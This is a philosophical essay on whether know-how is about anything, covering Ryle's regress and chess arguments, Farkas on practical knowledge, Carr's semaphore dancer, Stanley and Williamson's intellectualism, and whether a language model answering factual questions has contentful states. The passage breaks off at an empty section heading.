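# Know-how and factual knowledge: whether abilities are about anything, and what it means to say that an artificial system knows

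## Abilities, factual knowledge and aboutness: the question and its terms

Know-how is knowing how to do something, such as swim or tie a shoe. Factual knowledge is knowing that something is the case, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers have argued about how the two relate at least since Gilbert Ryle made the distinction famous in the 1940s. Part of the argument concerns aboutness, or whether each kind of knowledge is about anything. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France has a true thought about a city and a country. It is much less obvious that knowing how to swim is about anything, or that it can be true. Some philosophers conclude that only factual knowledge is about something. Others hold that know-how is itself factual knowledge, and still others that it is about the world in its own way.

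A woman learned to swim as a child and gets across the pool whenever she tries. If someone asks her how she keeps afloat or when she breathes, she has no answer, or gives a wrong one. A man knows from a school atlas that Paris is the capital of France, though he has never been there.

The woman plainly has an ability, a power to do something reliably in suitable conditions. The definition mentions conditions because nobody succeeds everywhere. Farkas (2018), in *Know-How and Non-Propositional Intentionality*, gives the example of changing a ceiling light, which requires a ladder and being reasonably sober. Having an ability is not enough to show knowledge, so we can say that turtles are able to swim without saying that they know anything.

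Philosophers dispute whether know-how is more than ability, but almost all agree that not every ability amounts to know-how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* retells a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes that her smoking will do it. Whenever she smokes, she also taps on the cigarette packet without noticing. Joe does not mind the smoke but cannot stand the tapping. Susie therefore annoys Joe every time she tries, yet she does not seem to know how to annoy him. Theories differ over what she lacks, which may be a true belief about what annoys him or control over annoying him. On Farkas's account, an ability becomes practical knowledge when a person has developed or refined it by reflecting on ways to succeed, as people usually do when they learn to swim and turtles do not. She singles out this narrow notion because it resembles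 factual knowledge as a human achievement, and she does not claim that it covers everything people call "knowing how".

De Brigard, in *Know-How, Intellectualism, and Memory Systems*, illustrates the traditional contrast between factual knowledge and know-how with two examples. To say that Laura knows that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela is to relate her to a true proposition, whereas Joaquin may know how to dance salsa without knowing that what he is dancing is salsa. A proposition is something true or false that a person can believe or assert. The English sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and its French translation express the same one. Factual knowledge requires more than believing a true proposition. Hannon, in *Knowledge, Concept of*, describes a person who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has decent grounds for the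 belief, but it is true by luck, and most philosophers deny that it is knowledge.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, the property of being about or directed at something. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. The object can be far away. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Ava believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist although she has never seen him. The man's belief is about Paris in the same way. The object also need not exist. People admire Sherlock Holmes, but nobody can kiss him, because kissing requires two real parties. The swimmer's contact with the water also requires both to be real. But a floating log has the same contact, so if her know-how has intentionality, the contact alone cannot be the reason.

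The content of a state is different from its object. Content is what the state presents as being so, and it fixes the conditions under which the state is correct. For example, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for one planet, but someone who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. The two thoughts concern the same planet but differ in content. Content does not always have to be propositional. *Episodic Memory as a Propositional Attitude* gives the example of a picture of the Colosseum, which can be more or less accurate without being true or false.

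A representation is an inner state that has content and that a system uses because of that content. The man's belief about Paris is a representation because he can use it to answer a quiz question or plan a visit to the French parliament. The rings of a tree match its age, but they are not a representation because the tree doesn't use them on the basis of that match.

### Two senses of "intentional"

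In everyday English, to do something intentionally is to do it on purpose. The literature on know-how uses the word in this sense all the time, often within a page or two of the philosophers' sense. In Ryle's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on know-how, a clown who tumbles on purpose employs know-how, while a clumsy person who takes the same fall does not. Nearly all parties to the debate accept that whoever does something on purpose knows how to do it. Many also accept the converse, and say that knowing how to do something just is having the ability to do it on purpose. That would explain the case of Susie, who can annoy Joe, but not by doing on purpose the thing that annoys him.

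It does not follow from this that know-how has intentionality by definition. When the woman swims a length on purpose, she has an intention, and an intention is about something, as beliefs, hopes and fears are. It is still an open question whether the know-how she uses to carry out that intention is also about something. Conversely, the man's belief is about Paris whether or not he ever uses it to do anything on purpose.

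A serious argument connects the two senses. It adds the premise that nobody acts on purpose without a belief about the means, and a belief about means has a proposition as its content. But the premise is controversial and needs a defence beyond the fact that the two senses share a word. It is therefore safer to say that the clown acts "on purpose".

### Memory for facts and memory for skills

Psychologists make a distinction much like the philosophers' one. Semantic memory is lasting memory for facts and meanings, without recall of the occasion of learning. *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory* gives the capitals of countries as its example, and someone can know a capital after forgetting the atlas they learned it from. Procedural memory, such as a motor skill, is lasting memory that appears as improved performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) maps declarative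 memory, which includes semantic memory and memory for personal episodes, onto factual knowledge, and procedural memory onto know-how.

The fit is only rough. Memory can preserve a falsehood, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but nobody can know a falsehood. A person who looks out of the window and sees rain knows a fact that may never enter lasting memory. Know-how can also depend partly on remembered facts, as when a cook makes a dish by remembering a recipe. And procedural memory belongs to a wider category that includes things nobody would call know-how. *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* lists habits, skills, priming and simple conditioning together as nondeclarative; priming is what happens when someone recognises the word "Toronto" faster after seeing "CN Tower". De Brigard, who reviewed the studies of patients with amnesia that provide much of the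 evidence for the mapping, concludes that neither kind of knowledge is identical to one kind of memory or depends on it alone.

Psychologists usually define nondeclarative memory negatively, as memory that does not involve storing and retrieving content that the person could, at least in principle, bring to consciousness. This definition leaves room for content that never becomes conscious, so it does not settle whether skills have content or are about anything. Kirk Michaelian, a philosopher of memory, makes the stronger claim that only declarative memory stores and retrieves content. Showing that the swimmer's skill lacks content therefore requires an argument beyond the way psychologists classify memories.

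### Three questions about know-how

Discussions of know-how and aboutness often run together three questions:

- Is know-how knowledge of propositions?
- Does know-how have content of any kind?
- Is know-how directed at anything?

A state is directed, in the relevant sense, if it is aimed at an object or activity, whether or not it has content. For the man's knowledge of Paris, the answer to every question is yes. This is probably why the questions are easily confused. If we take factual knowledge as the model, a state that isn't propositional seems not to be about anything.

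The answers depend on one another, but only in one direction. A state that consists in knowing a proposition has content, because a proposition is true or false. A state that presents something as being so is directed at what it presents. Conversely, the picture of the Colosseum has content without being true or false, and philosophers still dispute whether a state can be directed without having any content.

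Four consistent views of the swimmer remain. Intellectualism is the view that knowing how to do something is, or requires, knowing facts about how to do it. An intellectualist can say that the woman knows, of some way of moving, that it is a way for her to swim. She can know this without being able to say it if the knowledge is tacit, meaning that others attribute it to her to explain her performance although she cannot state it. Anti-intellectualism is the view that know-how is a distinct kind of knowledge, usually an ability or disposition. Anti-intellectualists can take three positions on the swimmer. They may accept that her skill has content, for example in motor representations (inner states that break a movement down into the most basic operations the body can carry out), but deny that this content is propositional. They may deny that the skill has content but accept that it has directedness.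 Or they may deny both, in which case her know-how is not about anything, though she still has it and it is still useful.

People most often overlook the view that know-how is directed but not propositional, and the swimmer shows how someone could hold it. Suppose an instructor points to a person in the water and truly tells a beginner that this is a way the beginner could swim too. The beginner believes it and now knows a true proposition about how to swim, but may still drown if thrown into the pool. Intellectualists reply that the beginner grasps the right proposition in the wrong way, as something pointed out rather than practically. But if this reply fails and the swimmer's know-how is not a proposition at all, then the right measure of it is not truth but, as Farkas argues, whether she reliably gets across.

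Her know-how may still be directed. Farkas contrasts it with states that some philosophers regard as undirected, such as a vague anxiety that colours everything but is not about anything in particular. Knowing how to sail a dinghy is directed at sailing, and at the sails, the rudder, the wind and the waves. Knowing how to swim is directed at the water, the far wall and the stroke itself. Intellectualists can accept all this, so directedness alone does not decide between them and their opponents. Farkas points out that everyone agrees that love is directed at the person loved, including those who think that love consists of attitudes towards propositions about that person. The philosopher David Carr argued that know-how takes an act as its object, whereas factual knowledge takes a proposition, but intellectualists can answer that know-how concerns an act by way of a proposition about the act.

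So the combination is coherent. It is less certain that it is true of the swimmer, because Farkas's description fits best while a skill is in use. In the pool the woman sees the wall and intends to reach it, and perhaps her perceptions and intentions account for all the directedness there is. The man's belief, however, is about Paris even when he is asleep. A defender of directed know-how has to say whether the woman's ability to swim is also directed at something while she is asleep, and if so, what makes it directed.

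All three questions arise again with trained networks, which are computer programs built from many simple connected units. The makers of a network supply examples, such as photographs with labels, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs mostly match the labels. The network can then sort photographs, although nobody has stated what makes a cat a cat. This resembles practice more than instruction. *Imagery in the entropic associative memory*, which presents a computer model of memory, classes the model's trained components as procedural, by analogy with the motor abilities people acquire through rehearsal, and keeps the word "declarative" for a separate store. But the analogy concerns how a system learns, which does not settle what it has learned. Children learn their multiplication tables by repetition, and what they learn includes facts.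 A language model, a network that learns from a great deal of text to continue a passage, can supply the word "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France. The answer is correct, and training has made the model reliable at giving it, so a single system combines the man's case and the woman's case. Its reliability might rest on an inner state with the content that Paris is the capital of France, which the model uses because of that content, or it might be an ability to produce the right words without any such state.

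## The argument that only factual knowledge is about something

The argument that the swimmer's know-how is not about anything has five steps. It is a reconstruction from the work of several authors, some of whom reject its conclusion.

1. A state is about something only if it has conditions of correctness, so that it can be right or wrong depending on how things are.
2. Items of semantic memory have conditions of correctness.
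3. An ability has none. Its exercises succeed or fail, but the ability itself is not true or false.
4. Know-how is ability.
5. So know-how is about nothing.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 together yield the conclusion, and premise 2 supplies the contrast with factual knowledge. If someone remembers Sydney as the capital of Australia, the memory is wrong about Australia, and it could hardly be so without being about Australia. This step uses the converse of premise 1, that whatever has conditions of correctness is about something, which few people would dispute.

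The claim that only factual knowledge is about something needs to be restricted. Farkas points out that people also speak of knowing a person or a city, as Leonard knows New York, and that French has a separate verb for this, *connaître*. Such acquaintance has an object, and it may not consist in knowing truths. Farkas argues elsewhere that it is not knowledge in the sense that matters to epistemology. A defender of the argument can leave open whether it is, and compare factual knowledge with know-how alone.

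### The support for the premises

Premise 1 depends on the assumption that a state must have content to be about anything. Any state with content can be correct or incorrect, as Toribio (2015) stresses in *Opacity, Know-How States, and their Content*, so premise 1 follows if the assumption is true. Farkas mentions philosophers who similarly argued that sensations represent nothing because they lack propositional content.

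Chess best illustrates premise 3. Wallis (2008), in *Consciousness, Context, and Know How*, observes that computer scientists such as Herbert Simon have more often modelled the ability to play chess than beliefs about chess. Such research produces programs made of rules that pair a condition with an action. The moves a chess program generates are better or worse for winning, not true or false, and the program itself is more or less optimal. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, attributes to Ryle and his followers the general view that states of factual knowledge have contents that are true or false and states of know-how do not.

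A move does differ from an assertion, since a player who moves a bishop does not tell the audience how things stand on the board, as a commentator does by asserting that White is losing. But the example shows only that a move has no truth value, whereas premise 3 rules out correctness conditions of every kind, and the picture of the Colosseum can be accurate without being true. Wallis uses the example to show that we can assess know-how as knowledge although it is not true or false, since a move can be more or less justified in the circumstances. He does not use it to show that know-how is about nothing. Besides, a program can apply its rules on the right occasions only if some state inside it registers where the pieces stand, and that state can be wrong. A defender of premise 3 has to say that this state informs the ability but is not part of it.

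Premise 4 also goes back to Ryle. In a passage quoted in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Snowdon 2003), Ryle holds that when we call someone shrewd or silly, we attribute to them an ability or inability to do certain things, not knowledge or ignorance of some truth. More recently, *Abilities and Know-How Attributions* (Glick 2012) defended, with qualifications, the view that knowing how to do something is simply having the ability to do it. Glick drew his main support from what learning to do something involves.

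Farkas separates this tradition's negative claim, that know-how is not knowledge of truths, from its positive claim, that know-how is an ability. The argument depends on the positive claim, which someone could doubt while accepting the negative one. Susie's case is a counterexample to the simplest form of the positive claim, because she has a reliable power to annoy Joe without knowing how to annoy him. So a defender of premise 4 has to say which abilities are know-how.

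### Having an object and being an object

The claim that only factual knowledge is a target of intentionality can mean two things. The first is that only factual knowledge has an object, which the five steps are supposed to establish. The second is that only what a person knows factually can be an object of thought, something people can consider, doubt or assert.

Taken the second way, the claim is nearly right but tells us little, since propositions are by definition what people believe and assert. The man with the atlas can doubt that Paris is the capital of France, check, and then assert it, whereas nobody can doubt or assert swimming. The woman can doubt that she could still swim a length after a long illness, but she is then doubting a proposition about her skill. She can also wonder how to breathe while doing the crawl, but the answer she wants is again something true.

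None of this is relevant to whether her know-how is about anything. Nobody can doubt or assert Paris either, since Paris is a city, yet the man's knowledge is about Paris. So even with factual knowledge, what a person can assert is different from what their knowledge is about.

Intellectualists reject the claim in this sense too. According to Stanley, the swimmer knows a proposition, and even if she cannot describe her stroke, she can demonstrate it and say "this is a way for me to swim". He makes the same point about a boxer who cannot describe how he fights left-handed opponents.

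### Objects without propositions

Farkas replies to the claim that only factual knowledge is about something. She concedes that a state without propositional content might not be about anything. To find out whether know-how is such a state, she considers whether it involves the mind at all, and then whether the mind's part in it is directed at anything.

Know-how involves the mind, because even a bodily skill requires acting on purpose and some conscious control. On theories that make intentionality the mark of the mental, anything with a mental component is therefore about something. Opponents who believe that some mental features, such as sensations and moods, have no object are harder to answer. Farkas replies that know-how is not a mere feeling. In her example, when Shirley sails a dinghy, her mind engages with the boat and the wind in the way characteristic of someone who knows how to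 sail.

A state can have an object without having a proposition, as love does, so Shirley's know-how can have an object whether or not it consists in knowing a proposition.

Love and fear also count against premise 1. Farkas cites Alex Grzankowski, who observes that both have objects, although standards such as truth, accuracy and satisfaction do not seem to apply to them. A defender of premise 1 could answer that emotions have their own kind of correctness, since someone who fears a harmless spider is making some kind of mistake. But anyone who uses "correctness" that broadly will struggle to keep premise 3, because a way of swimming can suit the water or fail to suit it, and that looks like a kind of correctness too. To be sound, the argument needs a single sense of "correctness" that makes both premises true, but premise 1 is most plausible when the word covers a great deal, and premise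 3 when it covers only truth.

One might worry instead that too many things have directedness of this kind. Every ability is an ability to do something, just as a glass's fragility is a disposition to break, but nobody thinks that fragility is about breaking. If Shirley's know-how were directed at sailing merely because it is know-how *to sail*, it would be directed only in the sense that fragility is. Farkas appeals to what Shirley's mind is doing as she sails, not to the grammar of "know-how to sail", but this leaves her open to the earlier worry that perceptions and intentions supply all the directedness.

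### Practical knowledge as a reliable ability

Even if know-how has an object, one can ask why a state that is neither true nor false should count as knowledge. Farkas starts from the philosopher Edward Craig's suggestion that people attribute factual knowledge to flag reliable sources of information. She thinks flagging reliable performers is just as useful, and she calls what they have "practical knowledge".

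Farkas then borrows an example from Ernest Sosa, who compares forming a true belief with archery. A practised archer hits the bull's eye through skill, not luck, and a person with good eyesight likewise forms a true belief because of that eyesight. Farkas accepts the comparison but notices that the knowledge comes at a different point in each case. The person with good eyesight gains knowledge from the performance. The archer's performance puts an arrow in the target, but her practical knowledge is the competence she had before she shot.

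Farkas denies that this competence is the same as knowing instructions. She tried and failed to change the bulbs in her recessed ceiling lights until she found instructions on the internet, and now she regularly succeeds. She argues that her ability is still more than knowledge of the instructions, because a person can know that a method works without being able to carry it out. People who know the instructions can usually follow them, but only because they also have balance, basic coordination and a sense of left and right. That they usually can is an empirical generalisation about normal people, and it does not follow from what it is to know the instructions.

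Farkas requires that the person refine the ability through reflection and also try on purpose, which excludes the reliability of a perceptual system. These requirements exclude much of what people ordinarily call knowing how. *New Scientist* reported that an ant "knows how" to treat itself against a fungal infection, and circus bears can ride bicycles, but neither animal has practical knowledge in Farkas's sense. Some human abilities don't count either. Farkas can reliably raise her finger and has some idea of how her body does it, but thinking about it never made her better at it.

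On Farkas's account, people who learn from instructions that are right by accident also lack practical knowledge. Charlie wants to change a light bulb and asks someone who knows nothing about bulbs, who invents an answer that happens to be correct. Bob learns to fly in a simulator that is accurate only by luck. The philosopher Ted Poston thinks that Bob does know how to fly, because he would handle a plane as well as other trainees and pass the same tests. Farkas answers that this shows only that Bob would succeed reliably. In her view, Charlie and Bob could still acquire practical knowledge if they kept using the instructions and came to appreciate that this is the way to do it. Her verdict depends on her narrow notion of knowledge, and she admits that intuition alone left her undecided about such cases.

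On this account, practical knowledge is a kind of ability, and we assess it by its success rather than its truth. Farkas therefore accepts much of what premises 3 and 4 say about abilities, but she resists the conclusion by denying that a state must be assessable for truth to have an object. Her reply does not depend on the requirement of reflection, which determines which abilities are knowledge but does not prevent a bear's cycling from being directed at the bicycle. A bear may even attend to the bicycle more closely than a practised human cyclist, since, as Farkas notes, reflection often fades once a person has learned the skill.

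### The dancer who performs a poem

Another objection concerns premise 4, the claim that know-how is ability. Stanley quotes an example that David Carr published in 1979. A famous dancer performs a piece from his repertoire that he calls Improvisation No. 15. A communications expert in the audience is astonished to see that the movements exactly match a semaphore recital of Gray's *Elegy*, an eighteenth-century English poem. Semaphore is a code that signals letters by the position of the arms. The dancer is unaware that his movements spell out the poem.

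Carr holds that the dancer knows how to perform Improvisation No. 15 but does not know how to perform the *Elegy* in semaphore, even though the movements are the same. The dancer does have the ability to perform the *Elegy* in semaphore, because he has just done so and could do it again tomorrow.

If Carr is right, replacing one description of the dance with the other turns a true statement about what the dancer knows how to do into a false one, while a statement about what he is able to do stays true. Know-how then cannot simply be ability. Philosophers call a context opaque if such a replacement can change a truth into a falsehood. Belief is the standard example, since someone can believe that Hesperus is a planet without believing that Phosphorus is, although both are Venus. So what the dancer knows how to do seems to depend on how he conceives of the task. That does not prove that his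 know-how is about something, but we would expect it if it were.

Stanley goes further and argues that know-how has conceptual content, because otherwise it would be a mystery why statements about it are opaque. Toribio agrees that the statements are opaque but argues that the inference confuses the nature of a state with the properties of the sentences people use to attribute it.

On her own view, someone who knows how to do something is in a state that represents their way of doing it, accurately or inaccurately, as a mental map represents a town. Borrowing from the philosopher Richard Heck, she points out that maps do not combine as sentences do. No map is the negation of another, and a person can find the way somewhere without being able to give directions. If she is right, a practical state can have conditions of correctness without having a proposition as its content, which undermines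 the reasoning behind premise 3. She also rejects premise 4, because she takes know-how to be a cognitive state and not an ability.

*Opaque Contexts and Knowing How* (2012), a blog post replying to Stanley, disputes Carr's description of the case. Suppose the astonished spectator goes backstage and tells the dancer what he has just done. The dancer learns something, but it would be absurd to say that he acquires a new skill from a short conversation. So he already knew how to perform the *Elegy*, and what he lacked was the factual knowledge that his dance also fits the other description. The post also suggests that if the dancer is improvising, he might perform the piece again without producing the poem, in which case the two descriptions do not pick out the same kind of act. This suggestion is weaker, because Carr describes the piece as part of the dancer's repertoire.

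### Wallis's diagnosis

Wallis agrees with Carr that the dancer does not know how to perform the *Elegy* in semaphore, but he disagrees about why. Carr thought people know how to do something only if they can entertain it as a purpose, are acquainted with the practical procedures it requires, and have recognisable success at it. He thought the dancer fails the first condition.

Wallis shows that the dancer meets all three requirements. The dancer can decide to perform the *Elegy* in semaphore as his next piece, while wrongly believing that it is some other dance. He is familiar with the procedures, since they are the steps of his own dance. He succeeds at performing the *Elegy* whenever he performs No. 15, without realising it.

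According to Wallis, the dancer lacks a functional connection between his ability and the dance described as a semaphore recital. If someone asks him for the *Elegy* in semaphore, he looks puzzled and says he does not know that one. He can make all the movements, but the request does not prompt him to do so. Wallis concludes that know-how is a reliable link between an ability, the person's represented knowledge, and the circumstances that call for the task.

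He gives two further examples. A woman who loses her sight still knows how words are spelled and how sentences are built, and she can still intend to read. But she no longer knows how to read, and won't until she learns braille and connects what she knows with touch. The other example compares a game of sliding squares around a small frame to unscramble a message with a game of putting a column of letters in order by swapping them according to a rule. The games are formally equivalent, so every position in one corresponds to a position in the other. But a player who has learned a winning method for the letters may still be terrible at the sliding puzzle, and can use the method there only after learning how to translate the positions.

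Wallis's full definition applies to cognitive tasks, which he specifies partly by a function from inputs to acceptable outputs. For the dancer, the inputs are requests for dances and the outputs are sequences of movements. Performing No. 15 when asked for it and performing the *Elegy* when asked for it are therefore different tasks, although the same movements would complete both. Someone knows how to perform a task if they have and use a manageable set of processes whose outputs reliably meet the task's conditions of success across the task's situations. The processes must also be at least as reliable on suitable inputs as they are in general.

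This definition does not require a conscious purpose or an explicit grasp of rules. Wallis counts as know-how both the visual system's detection of edges and the way caddis fly larvae, which have only a few hundred neurons, build and repair their protective cases. Farkas's account excludes both. With this broader definition, Wallis can explain why the dancer's know-how depends on the description of the task without first assuming that know-how is about anything. The explanation would need only a process that reliably produces a certain series of movements in response to a certain kind of request. Wallis says the link the dancer lacks is conceptual, but a larva presumably has no concept of a case. The conditions of success in his definition apply to what the processes produce, so a defender of premise 3 could accept them and still deny that the know-how itself is correct or incorrect.

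Wallis also answers those who say that the dancer knows how to perform the *Elegy* and merely does not know that he knows. In his example, a semaphore expert tells the dancer that one of his dances is a rendition of the poem, but the conversation ends before the expert can say which. On the view Wallis opposes, the dancer now knows that he knows how, yet he still cannot perform the *Elegy* when asked. Critics may reply that he needs to know that the dance is No. 15. Wallis thinks this concedes his point, since that knowledge would supply the missing connection.

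Wallis adds a case in which aliens have built a chamber that could turn the dancer's movements into commands that steer a ship through an asteroid field. It is hard to believe that the dancer knows how to pilot the ship. Wallis reports that everyone he asked found it less plausible that the dancer had know-how as the imagined circumstances became more remote, though he acknowledges that he has not tested this systematically.

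The alien ship example is a good reason to deny that people know how to do everything their movements could accomplish. The interrupted conversation is less decisive, because the connection there is completed by the fact that No. 15 is the semaphore *Elegy*, which is exactly what the blog post says the dancer is missing. A defender of the original argument could therefore divide know-how into a bodily ability, which stays the same under every description and is about nothing, and factual knowledge of what the movements amount to. The conclusion that know-how is about nothing would then be too strong, but the distinctively practical part of know-how would still not be about anything.

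Alternatively, the defender could revise premise 4 to say that know-how is the ability to do something on purpose. The dancer cannot perform the *Elegy* on purpose, so he would lack the relevant ability as well as the know-how, and Carr's contrast between the two would disappear. But this makes premise 3 harder to defend, because an intention to perform the *Elegy* has content, and it is no longer obvious that an ability to carry out such intentions lacks content.

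### Which premise each objection attacks

Farkas's reply and the dancer leave the argument in doubt without settling what know-how is. Three further objections each deny one of its premises outright:

- Intellectualists deny premise 4, that know-how is ability, because they hold that it is or requires knowledge of facts.
- Philosophers who believe that a skill can be directed at the world without having content deny premise 1, that a state is about something only if it has conditions of correctness.
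- Those who hold that skills depend on motor representations, and that these can be correct or incorrect, deny premise 3, that an ability has no conditions of correctness.

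## Whether knowing how is itself knowledge of facts

If know-how is knowledge of facts, the woman in the pool knows something true about swimming, and her knowledge is about the world just as the man's knowledge of Paris is. Ryle gave the best-known arguments against this view in a 1945 lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That*, and again in his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949). His opponents, whom he called intellectualists, believed that people act intelligently only when they consider a proposition, such as a rule for doing the thing well, and then apply it.

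### The regress argument

Ryle's main argument is that if this were true, nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs one version in roughly these steps:

1. Whoever does something uses know-how.
2. Know-how is knowledge of a proposition.
3. To use knowledge of a proposition, a person has to consider that proposition.
4. Considering a proposition is itself something people do.
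5. So whoever considers a proposition uses more know-how, and has to consider yet another proposition, and so on without end.

A chess player would have to consider a rule about when to castle, then a rule about how to consider rules, and would never touch the king. Ryle compares this to a world where nobody can borrow money because nobody has any to lend. Since people do play chess, at least one of the first four claims is false, and Ryle blamed the claim that know-how is knowledge of a proposition. (John Searle later used a related regress, about how people apply any mental content at all.)

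Ryle adapts another example from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher points out that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Adding more such statements will not help. Ryle infers that knowing a rule of inference means being able to draw the inference, not having one more piece of information. An intellectualist can answer that a pupil who never draws such inferences does not understand the word "if", but this answer relies on a disputed theory of meaning.

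The claim that whoever does something uses know-how is too strong, since people trip and digest food without using any. If we restrict the claim to what people do on purpose, the regress stops as soon as someone considers a proposition without doing so on purpose. For example, a driver who brakes because she knows that the light ahead is red considers that proposition, but not on purpose. The philosopher Carl Ginet attacked the claim that people have to consider a proposition to use their knowledge of it. In a passage quoted in *Skill*, a 2017 paper by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, Ginet observes that whenever he leaves the room, he automatically uses his knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without putting it into words. This is knowledge of a fact, and people use it as unreflectively as they use a skill.

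These replies defeat the five steps, but they may not answer the argument Ryle intended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he was attacking the idea that intelligence requires special inner acts of grasping truths. Most intellectualists today say that know-how is a lasting state of knowledge, which a person can have while thinking about something else, so the regress does not refute them.

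Part of Ryle's worry remains, however. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot when reversing acts intelligently, even if she did not remember on purpose. A player may likewise think of a fitting maxim at the right moment, or of a useless one. If applying the right knowledge is itself intelligent, and everything intelligent requires know-how, the regress starts again. Stanley answers that automatic mechanisms apply the knowledge. Ellen Fridland argues in *Problems with Intellectualism* that this answer cannot adequately account for skilled action, and she has argued elsewhere that skill requires a kind of control that knowledge of propositions does not fully explain. Stanley can reply that Ryle has a similar problem. If people need know-how to use their factual knowledge, they would seem to need further know-how to use that know-how.

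### The clever chess player

Ryle also argued that a clever chess player could tell a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of, and the opponent could memorise them all and still play stupidly. Philosophers call this the sufficiency argument because it concludes that no amount of factual knowledge is enough for know-how. He added that a clever cook may never have considered any general truths about cooking, so he doubted that such knowledge is necessary either.

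He foresaw the reply that the stupid player has only memorized some words and does not really know the maxims. He answered that even if the right maxim occurred to the player at the right moment, the player might not see that it applied or how to apply it.

But later in the lecture Ryle sets a demanding standard for knowing a fact. He imagines someone who can recite a list of road distances that includes the distance from Oxford to Henley. When told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, this person cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle says that such a person no longer knows the distance between Oxford and Henley. By this standard the stupid player does not know the maxims, so intellectualists can say that someone who really knew them would play well. This reply creates a difficulty for them, because it makes knowing a fact depend partly on knowing how to use it. Ryle thought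 that factual knowledge presupposes know-how, both for this reason and because people must know how to find things out before they can discover any facts.

Ryle also argues in the lecture that people tend to write down the principles of a practice as instructions, such as recipes, which nobody can affirm or deny. This argument is weaker than it looks, because although "Beat the eggs" is not true or false, it is true or false that beating the eggs is part of a way to make an omelette. Ryle considered the suggestion that cooks know general truths about which actions lead to which results, and answered that someone could accept all of them and still not know how to cook. So the argument from recipes depends on the argument from the stupid chess player.

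In *The Concept of Mind* Ryle adds that know-how comes in degrees. He says that a person can partly know how to do something but cannot partly know a fact, and that people acquire a skill gradually but can learn a fact all at once. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, replies that someone who knows to some extent how to swim knows part of the answer to the question of how to swim. Clearly factual knowledge can be partial in the same way. A guest who can name six of the ten people at a party partly knows who came, although each thing she knows is a complete fact. This explains partial know-how well, but it is less convincing for a swimmer who knows the whole stroke and gets better at it over the years, unless practice can improve the way she grasps what she already knows.

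### Training and drill

Ryle himself thought that know-how was more than ability. A well-regulated clock keeps good time, but nobody calls it clever. Drill can teach a circus seal to perform complicated tricks, and it can teach recruits to march perfectly without thinking. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* Ryle calls the result a blind habit. To learn to shoot and read maps, the recruits have to use their heads. They learn to judge their own performance, what counts as a mistake, and how to avoid or correct it. Ryle calls this a skill, though he allows that skills contain habits.

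He insists that doing something intelligently means doing it in a certain manner, and that the intelligence is not a second process behind the performance. A person can argue well without also consulting the rules of logic.

Ryle therefore supports premise 4, that know-how is ability, only if "ability" means an intelligent capacity. But this makes premise 3, that an ability has no conditions of correctness, harder to defend. A defender of premise 3 could say that the chess program's state that registers the position informs the ability without being part of it. This reply is harder to apply to the states in which Ryle's recruits register their own mistakes, because the ability to judge those mistakes distinguishes their skill from a habit.

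### The grammar of "knows how to"

Kent Bach, in his review of Stanley's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says that most philosophers took Ryle's distinction for granted until Stanley and Williamson revived the debate in a 2001 paper. Stanley and Williamson argue mainly from grammar. If Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows a fact about some shop that answers a question. The same is true of knowing when the film starts or whom to ask. "Mary knows how to swim" appears to have the same structure, so here too she should know a fact that answers a question.

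In "Mary knows how to swim", the question "how to swim" can mean how one ought to swim, how Mary ought to swim, how one could swim, or how Mary could swim. Stanley and Williamson choose the last. Knowing one answer is enough, since a person can know how to make pasta by knowing a single recipe. The first version of their analysis is that Mary knows how to swim if and only if, for some relevant way of swimming, she knows that it is a way for her to swim.

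Critics object that other languages work differently. In French, *Marie sait nager* is literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Stanley replies that the French sentence contains an unspoken question. That reply doesn't work for Russian, which attributes know-how with a verb, *umetj*, that never introduces a question or a that-clause. Pavese argues that sentences with *umetj* can still be equivalent to sentences that say someone knows how to do something. When Russian speakers say that John knows how to play the piano but cannot (using *umetj*) play it, they may mean that he knows how people play the piano but not how he himself could. If so, the evidence from other languages is compatible with intellectualism but hardly supports it, and Pavese thinks the best case for the view is not linguistic.

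In *Knowing How* (2012), a collection they edited, John Bengson and Marc Moffett propose a different reading. They hold that to know how to do something is to know a way of doing it, much as people know a city, and to have a correct and complete conception of that way. The second condition excludes a swimmer from the tropics who has no idea what snow is. She knows swimming motions well, and they are a way to escape an avalanche, but she does not know how to escape one. Pavese objects that this reading does not fit the verb "learn". A person can know the capital of Italy by knowing Rome, but learning the capital of Italy means learning a fact, and people learn how to do things.

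Pavese prefers the argument from acting on purpose, which has the premise that nobody does something on purpose without a belief about the means. A person who defuses a bomb by cutting a wire at random does not defuse it on purpose, which suggests that the belief must amount to knowledge. In Pavese's own example, Miriam, who has been blind since birth, learns the rules of chess as rules about numbers. When she gains her sight and sees a chessboard, she can translate her rules into moves in two ways, one of which swaps the roles of king and queen. She understands both sets of rules perfectly, but she cannot play chess on purpose until someone tells her which set is chess.

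Miriam's case is good evidence that some know-how requires knowing a fact, but it is less clear that all know-how does. Kieran Setiya imagines someone recovering from a paralysing injury who does not believe that he can clench his fist, tries anyway, and succeeds. He seems to clench it on purpose without believing that he can. Pavese replies that the patient must have given success some chance, and that even this low degree of confidence can count as knowledge.

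### Knowing a way in a practical manner

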